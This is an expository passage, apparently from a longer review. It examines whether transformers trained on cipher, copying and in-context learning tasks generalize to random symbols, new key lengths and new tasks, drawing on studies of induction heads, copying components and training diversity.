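The way a transformer represents position may also matter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained transformers to continue repeating strings of digits with periods of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. One version encoded each token's absolute position, and the other used rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Both were almost perfect on the training periods, but on the unseen period of 7, the rotary version remained accurate while the absolute version got much worse.

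The absolute version did surprisingly well on one untrained period, 2, with about 80 per cent accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the even periods in its training and don't count it as real extrapolation. The arithmetic is the same as for the 16-letter key, since copying from 4, 6, 8 or 10 places back also gives the right digit when the period is 2. GPT-2, whose design Korrapati and colleagues followed, also uses absolute positions, but it learns its position vectors in training, while the version in this comparison used fixed ones.

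The fixed-length Vigenère model can handle new text but not a new key length. It decodes random letters perfectly once it has seen the key, so the decoding step doesn't rely on English. But it can't read a message with a 20-letter key, even though the repetitions in the prompt contain all the information it needs. Someone who ran only the random-letter test might have concluded that the model had learned to solve Vigenère ciphers in general.

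### Training on many key lengths

The obvious remedy is to vary the key length in training, so that no single distance works for every message. Korrapati and colleagues trained another model with key lengths drawn uniformly from 4 to 32. Its accuracy rose gradually with the number of examples but levelled off at around 70 per cent, even with the maximum of 1,535. Even the longest key completes 47 cycles in that many examples, so a lack of information can't explain the errors.

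Their baseline for this task searches over key lengths, keeping a separate table of shifts for each of the 29 possible lengths. It discards a length as soon as two pairs that should have the same shift have different ones. If all the remaining lengths give the same shift for the next letter, it uses that shift. Otherwise it gives no answer. They report that it reaches 100 per cent after 32 examples.

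Taken literally, this procedure needs slightly more than 32 examples. A 32-letter key has not repeated by then, so the search can't rule out a key of that length. If the true length is 20, the two candidate keys will usually predict different next letters. One more example normally eliminates the wrong key, since unrelated shifts match only one time in 26. With random keys, the expected accuracy is about 97 per cent after 33 examples and 99.9 per cent after 34. The model was still well below this accuracy with 45 times as many examples.

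An average of 70 per cent could mean that the model decodes some key lengths perfectly and fails on others. For example, the average would be 70 per cent if it solved every length from 4 to 23 and scored at chance on the other nine. Korrapati and colleagues give some support for this by reporting that success declined quickly as keys got longer, but they don't give accuracies for each length.

Part of the score could also come from predicting English. When the model can't determine the shift, it can still guess the next letter from the text so far. If 40 per cent of these guesses were right, for example, the model would need to decode only half of the letters to reach 70 per cent overall. A random-letter test would be informative here well beyond the first 32 examples, because it would reduce the accuracy of the guesses to 3.8 per cent without affecting the decoding. The remaining accuracy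 would show how much of the message the model could decipher. The paper reports no such test for this model.

The model could also decode half of the messages without working out the key length. A shift copied from 120 letters back is correct for every key length that divides 120, and ten of the 29 lengths do. Fourteen of them divide 840, so copying from 840 letters back would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent on random text. More examples make longer distances available, so accuracy would rise gradually under this strategy as well. There is no direct evidence that the model does this, but the possibility makes partial success on varied key lengths weak evidence that the model searches for the right length.

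Short periods in the training data can also keep a model from learning a more general rule. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) used sequences in which each number is found by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder after division. A six-layer transformer trained on stretches of 512 numbers failed to generalize when all its training sequences had periods below 256. A plausible reason is that every such sequence repeats within the stretch, so the model can predict much of it without learning the formula.

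Korrapati and colleagues propose a larger model, longer training, or a curriculum that starts with a fixed key length and gradually introduces variation. The main experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of what size alone might achieve. They trained transformers to add two repeating sequences of digits position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. This resembles Vigenère encipherment, which adds a repeating key to a message, except that both sequences repeat and neither is hidden. The training sequences had periods from 4 to 14, excluding pairs in which both periods were between 8 and 11.

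A three-layer model got 94.7 per cent of the digits right on combinations from training, 29.8 per cent on combinations omitted from training and 22.6 per cent when at least one period was outside the training range. A seven-layer model scored 99.9, 57.2 and 32.7 per cent. A bigger Vigenère model might therefore come much closer to the search baseline on keys of 4 to 32 letters but still be unable to decipher a message with a key of 40.

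## Do language models trained on ordinary text copy random tokens?

Language models trained on ordinary text learn to copy random tokens, and large ones copy random strings almost flawlessly. Smaller models can fail when the sequence is long. In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion weights predicted the second copy of a 1,024-token random sequence worse than uniform guessing would, even though the two copies together were half as long as its training texts.

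Korrapati and colleagues trained each of their models for a single cipher. General-purpose models learn to copy without such training, because names, phrases and quotations recur in almost any document. Researchers can therefore test whether an existing model can still copy text unlike anything it was trained on.

### Repeating a random sequence

The most widely used test of this kind draws L tokens uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary and writes the sequence twice in a row. It then records the model's loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the first copy, each token is independent of the ones before it, so no predictor can do better than chance. In the second copy, the model can predict each token only by copying it from the first, so a high loss there means the model failed to copy.

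Researchers usually state this loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm (one nat is 1.44 bits). A uniform guess over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V nats per token, which is 10.8 nats for the 1.7-billion-weight model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A model that copies with 99 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.01 nats, and one that gives the right token a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69 nats.

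The first token of the second copy is an exception, because a model without information about L can't predict when the sequence will start to repeat. Even a perfect copier has a loss of about 10.8 nats on that token. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 99 per cent everywhere else in the second copy would have an average loss over that copy of 0.18 nats for a sequence of 64 tokens and 0.02 for one of 1,024.

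The vocabulary is so large that chance repeats within the first copy have little effect. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 2 per cent of positions hold a token that also occurs elsewhere in the sequence. A model that predicted from only the current token would have two possible continuations at those positions, and splitting its prediction evenly between them would add about 0.014 nats to its average loss.

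Repeating an English passage gives a much weaker signal of copying, because a model that couldn't copy at all would still predict much of the second copy from grammar and vocabulary. The same 1.7-billion-weight model has an average loss of about 2.2 nats on web text, so copying could lower it by at most that much, compared with 10.8 nats or more on random tokens.

### How an induction head copies

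The best-known copying mechanism in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if the random sequence "light cat table water" is repeated and the model has reached "cat" in the second copy, the induction head finds the first "cat" and predicts "table". It depends on another head in an earlier layer.

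1. When the model processed "table" in the first copy, a previous-token head looked one position back and added a record to the position of "table" that the token before it was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a position with that record and finds "table".
3. The head copies the identity of "table" into the current position, which raises the probability of "table" as the next token.

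The search in step 2 uses information that the previous-token head has already written, so the two heads must be in different layers. This explains why researchers found induction heads in two-layer transformers but not in one-layer ones. In a variant, the first head finds the earlier "cat" and passes on its position, and the second head looks one place after it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. The paper uses a behavioural definition because tracing the mechanism through the weights is much harder in large models. It also points out that the rule works whatever the two tokens are, so it can "in some sense" work out of distribution.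 Lookup in the substitution cipher is almost the same operation, except that the model must restrict its search to the ciphertext positions.

Later work found that real induction heads are more complex than the two-step account suggests. In a small model studied in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an explanation close to the original one accounted for only 35 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss. A somewhat more general explanation, in which information also reaches the heads by other paths, accounted for 89 per cent. Saanum (2025) found that some heads also use the tokens before the matched one, which helps when a token has occurred several times with different successors.

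### Which tokens count as random?

Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, give three reasons for using repeated random tokens. First, psychologists test human memory with lists of random words, a reason specific to the paper's topic. Second, the test is the accepted way to define induction heads. Third, prompts unlike the training data bring out a head's abstract behaviour and avoid confounds from the normal statistics of text, which applies to random-character tests in general.

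They used the 100 most common English tokens for their own test rather than drawing from the whole vocabulary. They shuffled these tokens and wrote the shuffled list twice. Each token occurs exactly once per copy, so a single match always identifies the right place. A predictor that knew the list could also rule out tokens already used, so its average loss on the first copy would be 3.6 nats rather than 10.8.

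Other researchers shuffle real documents. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* because some tokens in a vocabulary hardly ever occur in training, and a model may handle those badly for reasons unrelated to copying. Shuffling destroys word order but keeps common tokens common, so the first copy is still partly predictable. Drawing tokens uniformly removes this predictability, but most of the tokens drawn are rare. A model could therefore pass with shuffled documents and do worse with uniform draws, even if its matching mechanism worked equally well on both.

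Attention heads that researchers identify using random tokens also seem to matter for ordinary text. Ji-An and colleagues disabled the 10 per cent of heads whose attention on the repeated list most resembled a model of human recall. Many, but not all, of these were induction heads. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a natural text than the 50th. In most of the models, this improvement shrank more than when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. They caution that some other property of these heads could be responsible, and that the remaining heads may partly compensate for the disabled ones.

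### A model that fails at longer distances

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 60 per cent of its tokens also appear in the few thousand tokens before them, so the models had many opportunities to learn copying. They then ran the test on uniformly random token sequences of different lengths.

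The standard models got worse as the distance between the two copies grew. The full-attention model, in which every position can use information from all earlier ones, had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy when the total length was 2,048 tokens. It had trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so this length was within its training range.

A loss of 13.8 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in a million, whereas a uniform guess gives it one in 49,152. The model did worse than uniform because it gave most of its probability to tokens that are common in ordinary text and very little to the rare ones that make up most of a random sequence. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with letters, where predicting with English frequencies instead of uniform ones adds 0.9 bits to the loss per random letter.

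The model's loss on the first copy, where it has nothing to copy from, would therefore be a better baseline for detecting copying than the loss of a uniform guess. If that loss were 15 nats, for example, the model could have copied 8 per cent of the tokens perfectly and still averaged 13.8 nats on the second copy. The result shows that copying mostly failed, though the model may have copied some tokens.

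The same model could retrieve information from much further back when the surrounding text was English. In another test, Godey and Artzi hid a random seven-digit number in filler sentences and asked for it at the end of the prompt. The standard full-attention model found the number nearly every time in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, wherever it was, so the model could copy unpredictable digits from more than 1,000 tokens back. However, it had a distinctive English phrase to search for, and it only had to copy a few digits, which are common tokens.

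Godey and Artzi adjusted the position encoding of their full-attention models after training so that the models could read longer documents. They used this adjustment in the number test but don't say whether they used it in the random-token test. If they did, it might have contributed to the high loss, though it evidently didn't prevent retrieval over the same distance in English.

### Adding an explicit copying component

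Godey and Artzi trained a second set of models on the same data with the same settings, but added a component that can point directly at an earlier position. A standard model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The added component instead computes a score for every earlier position and predicts whichever tokens are there. The final prediction is

p(next token) = (1 − λ) × p(standard output) + λ × p(copying component)

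where the model itself sets λ, between 0 and 1, at each step.

With this component, the full-attention model predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length. Both models learned from the same text, so a lack of evidence for copying in web pages can't by itself explain the standard model's failure. The results differ because one design can learn from that evidence and use it more easily than the other.

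This would hardly have shown up in tests on ordinary text. On web documents of 2,048 tokens, the same length as the random prompt, the two full-attention models had losses of 2.22 and 2.20 nats. Their losses differed by about one hundredth of a nat on web text, but by more than 13 nats on repeated random tokens.

Godey and Artzi attribute much of the benefit to the size of the vocabulary. A standard model with 1.7 billion weights has to predict among 49,152 tokens using a list of only 2,048 numbers. During training, the error signal has to pass back through the same short list, and in a smaller model they measured, it lost more than 99 per cent of its magnitude there. The copying component chooses among earlier positions, which are far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary, so more of the signal gets through.

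They tested this explanation on a simple task in which each sequence repeats a single randomly chosen symbol. With about 512,000 possible symbols, a standard model with 135 million weights got 34 per cent of the answers right, while a model with the copying component solved the task at every vocabulary size. The component did not improve performance on ordinary text in models that read one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 257. If this explanation is right, the cipher models of Korrapati and colleagues should not have the problem, because they used 256 numbers to choose among 26 letters.

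The number of induction heads was a poor predictor of copying ability. Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if, on average, a token in the second copy directed more than 30 per cent of its attention to the right place in the first. On sequences totalling 128 tokens, the standard models had 13 to 15 such heads out of 768. The models with the copying component copied better but had only four, presumably because that component did most of the copying.

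The copying component also helped more on natural text that the model couldn't predict well. In models with 135 million weights trained only on English, it reduced perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 2 per cent on English web text. On five other languages, the reduction ranged from 14 per cent for Arabic to 22 per cent for Mandarin Chinese. Unfamiliar languages are in this respect partway between English and random tokens, because copying earlier tokens helps more when the model has little other basis for predicting the next one.

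### Models with a fixed amount of memory

A transformer with full attention keeps information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the prompt. A recurrent model compresses all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. Copying random tokens should be especially hard for recurrent models, because random text can't be compressed. Storing 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 49,152 takes about 16,000 bits. A model that predicts web text as well as Godey and Artzi's could in principle store the same number of ordinary tokens in about 3,300 bits, by storing only the information it can't predict.

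A recurrent model could therefore reproduce a long English passage but fail on a random sequence of the same length, even if it used the same general procedure for both. The failure would reflect limited memory, not a reliance on English. Godey and Artzi also trained recurrent models called Gated DeltaNet, and the copying component lowered their perplexity on every collection of documents. They report only how well these models predict ordinary documents, which doesn't show how well the models copy random tokens.

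A transformer can have a similar limit if each layer attends only to nearby tokens. Godey and Artzi trained one whose layers could attend at most 256 tokens back. In the number test, this model found the number only when the number was within that window. The version with the copying component found it almost every time in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens.

### Why random strings can be easy to copy

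In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that much larger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5) copied uniformly random letters almost flawlessly. They tested strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters, with 50 strings for each length and type, and counted an answer as correct only if every letter matched. The models' training data almost certainly included passwords, file hashes and other random-looking strings, so random letters were probably less unusual for them than for a model trained only on educational web pages.

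The same models sometimes failed badly on strings with long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 output 79,984 characters. It gave no answer for 69 of the 250 strings of a single repeated letter and 43 of the 250 strings containing long runs, but it always answered when the letters were random.

Copying by matching explains this difference. In a string of 1,000 random letters, a given four-letter sequence has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring again. A model that has just written four letters can therefore find its place in the original and continue from there. In a run of 300 b's, every place looks the same, so the model has to keep track of how many it has written.

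Guo and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small transformers that they trained from scratch to copy strings. Only 10 per cent of the training strings were uniformly random, and the rest contained repeated letters. The models differed in how they represented position. For each model, the table gives the share of test strings on which every prediction was correct. These strings had nearly 2,000 letters, about the maximum training length.

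| Position encoding | Random letters | Long runs | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Fixed absolute positions | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotary embeddings | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Attention falls with distance | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Half the heads see only nearby tokens | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Distance from a marker, in repeating cycles | 100% | 100% | 100% |

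The model in the last row copies differently. Its first layer can record each letter's distance from a marker at the start of the string, using four cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps. Together, the cycles give each distance a distinct code until the combination repeats after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps. The model averaged 98 per cent on random strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, all longer than any in training, but fell to 0.35 per cent at 5,008. This drop just past 5,005 is strong evidence that the model retrieved letters by position rather than by matching.

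A model that matches and a model that counts can both score 100 per cent on random strings of 2,000 letters. A perfect score on random text therefore shows that a model can copy without help from English, but not which method it uses. There was a similar ambiguity with the fixed-length Vigenère model, which only became clear when the key length changed. In the repeated-token test, a head that always looked back a fixed distance would also succeed at one particular sequence length, so results at several lengths are better evidence of matching.

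### Separate routes for tokens and words

Language models can also copy English text a whole word at a time. Similarly, a person copying "windowpane" can reproduce it letter by letter or recognize the word and write it from memory. Feucht and colleagues found that language models have both token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names that span several tokens.

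To find heads that carry a whole name, researchers gave a model a prompt in which a random sequence, followed by a name, occurred twice. They also ran the model on a version with a different first half, which left nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before the name, and checked which tokens became more likely. A head that carried the whole name should make the name's second token more likely as well as its first, even though the second was two steps away. To find token heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and checked only the next token.

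The token heads and concept heads overlapped little. When a model was about to copy a word split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window", the next piece to write, while its concept heads attended to "ane", the last piece, where transformers tend to gather information about the whole word. The effect of heads on the second of two random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for names, so the concept heads were not simply copying several arbitrary tokens at once.

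Feucht and colleagues then disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary documents. They asked the models to repeat lists of ten items either unchanged or in another form, such as a translation or a synonym, using 1,024 prompts per task. The results were clearest for Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
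| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads disabled. Disabling 32 token heads, about 3 per cent of the model's total, made the model paraphrase a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and rearranged several phrases. Llama-3-8b, a later model, rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact equivalent.

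The separation was less clean in the other two models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also damaged translation and the other tasks that depend on meaning. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

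Random tokens test only the token route, because they don't form words that a concept head could recognize. If a model copies English well and random tokens badly, the most likely reason is that its token route is weak. The model may still copy English by a general rule rather than by recalling memorized passages, since a concept head can copy a word into a sentence that has never been written before. That rule applies only to meaningful units.

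Success on random tokens shows that the token route works, but the model may still rely on the concept route when it copies English words. Llama-2-7b could copy English with either group of heads disabled, so its accuracy on English alone could not have shown which route it normally used.

However, the two kinds of copying are at least partly linked in training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a training method called HAPAX, which suppresses the learning of copying by leaving out tokens that an induction head could predict. Accuracy at predicting the last token of a repeated random sequence was 66 per cent lower than in a normally trained model, and 89 per cent lower in a stricter version that left out 52.5 per cent of all tokens. Both models also repeated natural text poorly, even though knowledge of words and grammar might have helped there.

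## What in training decides whether a rule carries over to random input?

A model is more likely to learn a rule that works on random input if its training data varied so much that memorizing was slow or impossible. But variety helps only with the features that varied. A model trained on thousands of patterns may copy new ones perfectly and still fail at a kind of task that was absent from its training data.

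### Copying symbols with new frequencies

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small transformers on a copying task with a vocabulary of 64 arbitrary symbols. In each training sequence of 64 positions, a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice, and unrelated symbols filled the other positions. Symbol frequencies followed a power law, so a few symbols were common and most were rare, much like words in natural text. In the test, the symbols were uniformly random and the repeated segment was 25 symbols long.

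The main model had two layers with one attention head each. It first learned how common each symbol was and predicted the most common one, whatever the sequence contained. This lowered its error on power-law sequences but not on uniform ones, where any fixed guess is right one time in 64. After about 2,000 training steps, it abruptly learned to copy, and its error fell on both kinds of sequence.

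A one-layer model never reached the second phase. After 20,000 steps, its predictions still matched the power law almost exactly, even when the test symbols were drawn uniformly. It had learned which symbols were common but nothing about copying, which fits the finding that an induction head needs two layers.

The weights of the two-layer model suggest why its rule carried over. When the errors fell, the model began to compare symbols by something close to the dot product of their vectors, which tends to be largest when the two symbols are the same. This comparison works equally well for rare and common symbols, so changing their frequencies doesn't matter.

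After training, the model's error was lower on uniform sequences than on power-law ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to the longer repeated segment, which gives the model a stronger signal. The uniform symbols probably helped too. Two unrelated positions hold the same symbol with probability 1/64, the lowest possible with 64 symbols, so there are fewer accidental matches to mislead the model. The test changed symbol frequency and segment length together, so it can't separate their effects, but it does show that the model's rule still worked after both changes.

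### When memorizing is an alternative

In those sequences, every repeated segment was new. Song and colleagues also trained models on segments from a fixed pool of patterns. The model learned to copy with 1,000 patterns, needed more training steps with 750, and failed to generalize within 20,000 steps with fewer than about 740. Models trained on small pools still had low error on power-law sequences, because they had memorized the patterns.

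Memorizing a small pool predicts the training data better than copying does. Copying predicts only the second appearance of a segment, whereas a model that has memorized the pool can complete a pattern from its first few symbols both times. But each memorized pattern takes up some of the model's capacity, while the copying rule needs the same capacity however many patterns there are. A pool of 740 patterns contains up to about 64,000 bits (740 patterns of 14.5 symbols on average, at no more than 6 bits per symbol), and the model has roughly 40,000 weights, so storing all the patterns would have been difficult.

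The same argument applies to cipher keys. Korrapati and colleagues trained their substitution model on 1.28 million prompts, each with its own key. Each key takes 88.4 bits, so storing them all would take about 113 million bits, or 12 bits per model weight.

If a model trained on only 1,000 fixed keys, three pairs with different letters would usually be enough to identify the key, since they carry about 14 bits and choosing among 1,000 keys takes only 10. The model could then decode letters that hadn't appeared in the prompt, and so beat a perfect lookup decoder, but it might fail completely on a new key. A test with random plaintext wouldn't expose this weakness if it reused the training keys.

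### A race between two solutions

A model can also learn a rule instead of memorizing, long before memorizing becomes impossible. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. A model could memorize the tables and use the sequence to work out which chain it came from. Or it could count what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, a general rule that, unlike memorizing, also works on new chains.

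The models memorized the chains when there were fewer than about 94 and learned the rule when there were more, although they had room to memorize thousands. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In 64 training runs with 94 chains each, where only the random seed differed, some models learned the rule early and others hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to whether the model learns the rule or memorizes the chains first. Learning the rule takes about the same time however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer as their number grows. Whichever starts to work first comes to determine the model's predictions, and the other then gets little further training. When they tested this by slowing the learning of the rule without changing the model's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorizing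 by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. A limit on storage wouldn't explain why the speed of learning matters so much.

Storage seems to set a second threshold, at around 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, models learned the rule first but gradually replaced it with memorized tables, which predict the training data better. The closer the number of chains was to 7,000, the longer the replacement took. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the 7,000 figure from those times. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the models memorized, was about 5,000.

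A model in this middle range could therefore pass a test on new chains but fail it after more training. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a similar change in transformers trained on documents generated from a fixed set of topics. Above a certain number of topics, the transformers first learned a solution that relied on the context and later switched to one specialized to the training topics. The first solution lasted longer when there were more topics. The substitution model shouldn't lose its lookup rule this way, because every training prompt had a new key.

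Natural text seems to encourage both solutions at once. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so a model could memorize them. To test for in-context learning, they used new characters and assigned labels at random in each sequence.

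In-context learning improved when the same character tended to recur within a sequence, as a name does within a news story. It also improved when the number of character types rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, and when each type had several possible labels. Training on ciphers with a new key in every prompt takes this last property to its extreme, because no letter keeps the same meaning from one prompt to the next.

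Chan and colleagues found that models trained on equally common character types either learned from context or memorized labels, but didn't do both well. Models did both when the frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, roughly as word frequencies do in many languages. Those models memorized the labels of common characters but never those of rare ones. If language models behave similarly, they have little memorized knowledge of most items in a test on uniformly random tokens and have to rely on the prompt for them.

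### New inputs and new tasks

A random-character test changes how often familiar symbols appear, while a new cipher key or Markov chain gives the model a different task of the same general kind. Results about one type of change don't necessarily apply to the other.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used linear functions to study new tasks in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each example in the prompt had ten random numbers x and an answer y = w·x, where w was a hidden vector of ten weights, fixed throughout the prompt. The vector w corresponds to the cipher key and x to the letters. Every w had the same length, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction, where 180° would include the whole sphere.

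When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse on those outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks pointing in the opposite direction. With noisy answers, the transition came at about 135°.

This leap is smaller than it might sound, because in ten dimensions a 120° region already covers about 94 per cent of the sphere. But the share covered doesn't seem to determine where the transition happens. In three dimensions the transition also came at about 120°, although a region of that angle covers only 75 per cent of the sphere.

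Specialization also helped on familiar tasks when prompts were short. There, models trained on narrow regions predicted better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting linear functions. They could use what they had learned in training about likely values of w when the prompt had too few examples to determine it, much as the substitution model could use English letter frequencies.

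Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048, training 480 models in all. With few tasks spread over a wide region, models fitted the training tasks but failed on new ones, even those nearby. With many tasks in a narrow region, they generalized only within that region. Models generalized to the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

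A separate experiment drew tasks from the whole sphere but took the training inputs x from only part of one. There was again a transition, at about 105°, though it was less clean. Variety in the inputs therefore matters as well as variety in the tasks, and a model trained on a huge number of keys might still handle unfamiliar text badly. Enciphered English at least contains all 26 letters, so random letters are new combinations of familiar symbols rather than a region that training left out altogether.

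*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also shows theoretically that, for tasks in low-dimensional subspaces, training on diverse tasks can let a model handle regions with zero probability in training.

In all these cases, the new tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. The models of Wang and colleagues, which trained on linear functions, kept predicting as if the functions were linear even when they weren't. Training on a million linear functions, far more than models need to handle new linear ones, didn't improve their predictions on quadratic functions or small neural networks.

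Their experiment with new labels tests the two kinds of novelty separately. A linear function sorted the inputs into classes, and each prompt gave the classes arbitrary labels. When training covered a wide enough range of labels, the model could use labels from outside that range if they appeared in the prompt. When a quadratic function sorted the inputs instead, the model failed even though the prompt contained the right label, and widening the range of training labels made no difference.

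Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-3-8B. They assigned each word one of ten label words, using a random linear function of the word's vector. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The model did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs 20 times, so that it only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on a smaller version of the first task learned to do it, so the task isn't impossible for a transformer.

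These results make the success on substitution ciphers less surprising. In that test, the random letters were familiar symbols, the key was new in the same way as every training key, and the task was still lookup. Shortening the Vigenère keys from 32 letters to 20 was closer to changing the kind of task, because copying from 32 places back no longer worked.

Training on random strings doesn't guarantee a fully general rule, even when there are far too many strings to memorize. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes transformers that learned to copy uniformly random strings of up to 100 zeros and ones (there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of the maximum length alone). The models copied uniformly random strings perfectly but did poorly when one digit was much more common than the other. Such strings contain long runs of the same digit, where copying by matching fails.

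Having too many cases to memorize therefore pushes a model towards some rule that fits them, but not necessarily the intended one. The effect also depends on which features vary. In Kawata and colleagues' trigger task, varied distances encouraged matching, but a greater variety of trigger tokens discouraged it by weakening the signal for matching.

### Arbitrary symbols in pretrained models

The text used to train large language models isn't designed to teach a particular rule, so it is harder to tell which rules they have learned. To investigate this, Song and colleagues took eight open models with roughly 7 to 11 billion weights and ranked their attention heads by how strongly each behaved like an induction head on a repeated block of 25 random tokens. They then disabled the top 50 and measured accuracy on ordinary prompts and on versions with arbitrary symbols.

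In one task, Anna and Matthew go to the station, Anna gives a basketball to someone, and the model has to choose Matthew as the recipient. The symbol version replaces the names with strings such as "&^" and "#$". In another task, the prompt labels objects as sports, plants or animals, and the symbol version replaces those three labels.

Disabling the induction heads reduced accuracy on the symbol versions much more than disabling 50 random heads did, but it hardly affected the ordinary versions. Song and colleagues suggest that models can rely on memorized facts for ordinary prompts. This makes sense for the categories, because a model may have memorized that tennis is a sport. It doesn't explain the names, since a model can't have memorized who received the basketball.

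The separate copying routes that Feucht and colleagues found explain the names better. A test on random tokens selects heads that copy single tokens, so the removal may have missed the heads that copy whole words or names. Those heads could still copy ordinary names to the output, but not arbitrary symbols.

However, disabling heads can also reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary text. Song and colleagues also tested models on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions that models answer step by step, and on a version that replaced the names and objects with symbols and used random numbers. The table shows accuracy after they disabled 250 heads, about 5 per cent of each model's total.

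| Model | Questions | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | Ordinary | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama2-70B | With symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama3-70B | Ordinary | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama3-70B | With symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Accuracy collapsed on ordinary questions too, probably because step-by-step solutions keep reusing earlier results, which a model has to copy exactly. The collapse seems to depend on whether the task requires exact copying, and arbitrary symbols require it more often. Intact scores were higher with symbols, but that version used only 12 question templates, all built from questions that a smaller Llama model had already answered correctly, so the higher scores don't mean that symbols make mathematics easier.

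### Training without fixed symbols

A more radical approach is to prevent a model from learning what any symbol usually means. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, define a lexinvariant model as one that gives a text the same probability after any consistent renaming of its symbols:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every permutation π

For example, the model must assign "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because renaming the letters of one gives the other. A substitution cipher also just renames letters, so the model predicts enciphered English as well as it predicts English.

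A normal language model represents each token by a fixed vector learned in training. Huang and colleagues instead gave each symbol a new random vector in every training sequence and used that vector throughout the sequence. The model could therefore learn how symbols recur and combine, but not that "e" is common. The model also used these vectors to score possible next symbols, so it could output any symbol it could read.

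The lexinvariant model and the standard model it was compared with each had 150 million weights and were trained on a varied collection of text, reading one character at a time. The lexinvariant model predicted far worse early in a text, but after 511 characters its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the standard model, or about 1.76 bits per character against 1.00. A few hundred characters of context are therefore enough to recover most of what a standard model learns about characters in training.

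The model recovers this knowledge by implicitly deciphering the text. An ideal lexinvariant predictor considers every possible renaming π and combines their predictions:

p′(next symbol) = Σ P(π | text so far) × p(next symbol | text so far, read with π)

The first factor is the probability that π is the right renaming, and the second is an ordinary language model's prediction when the text is read under that renaming. Suppose a language has only two letters and two possible texts, "babbbb" and "ababab". After "aba", the text could be the second one as written or the first with its letters swapped, so the predictor gives a and b equal probability. If the next letter is b, only the second text fits, so the letter after that must be a.

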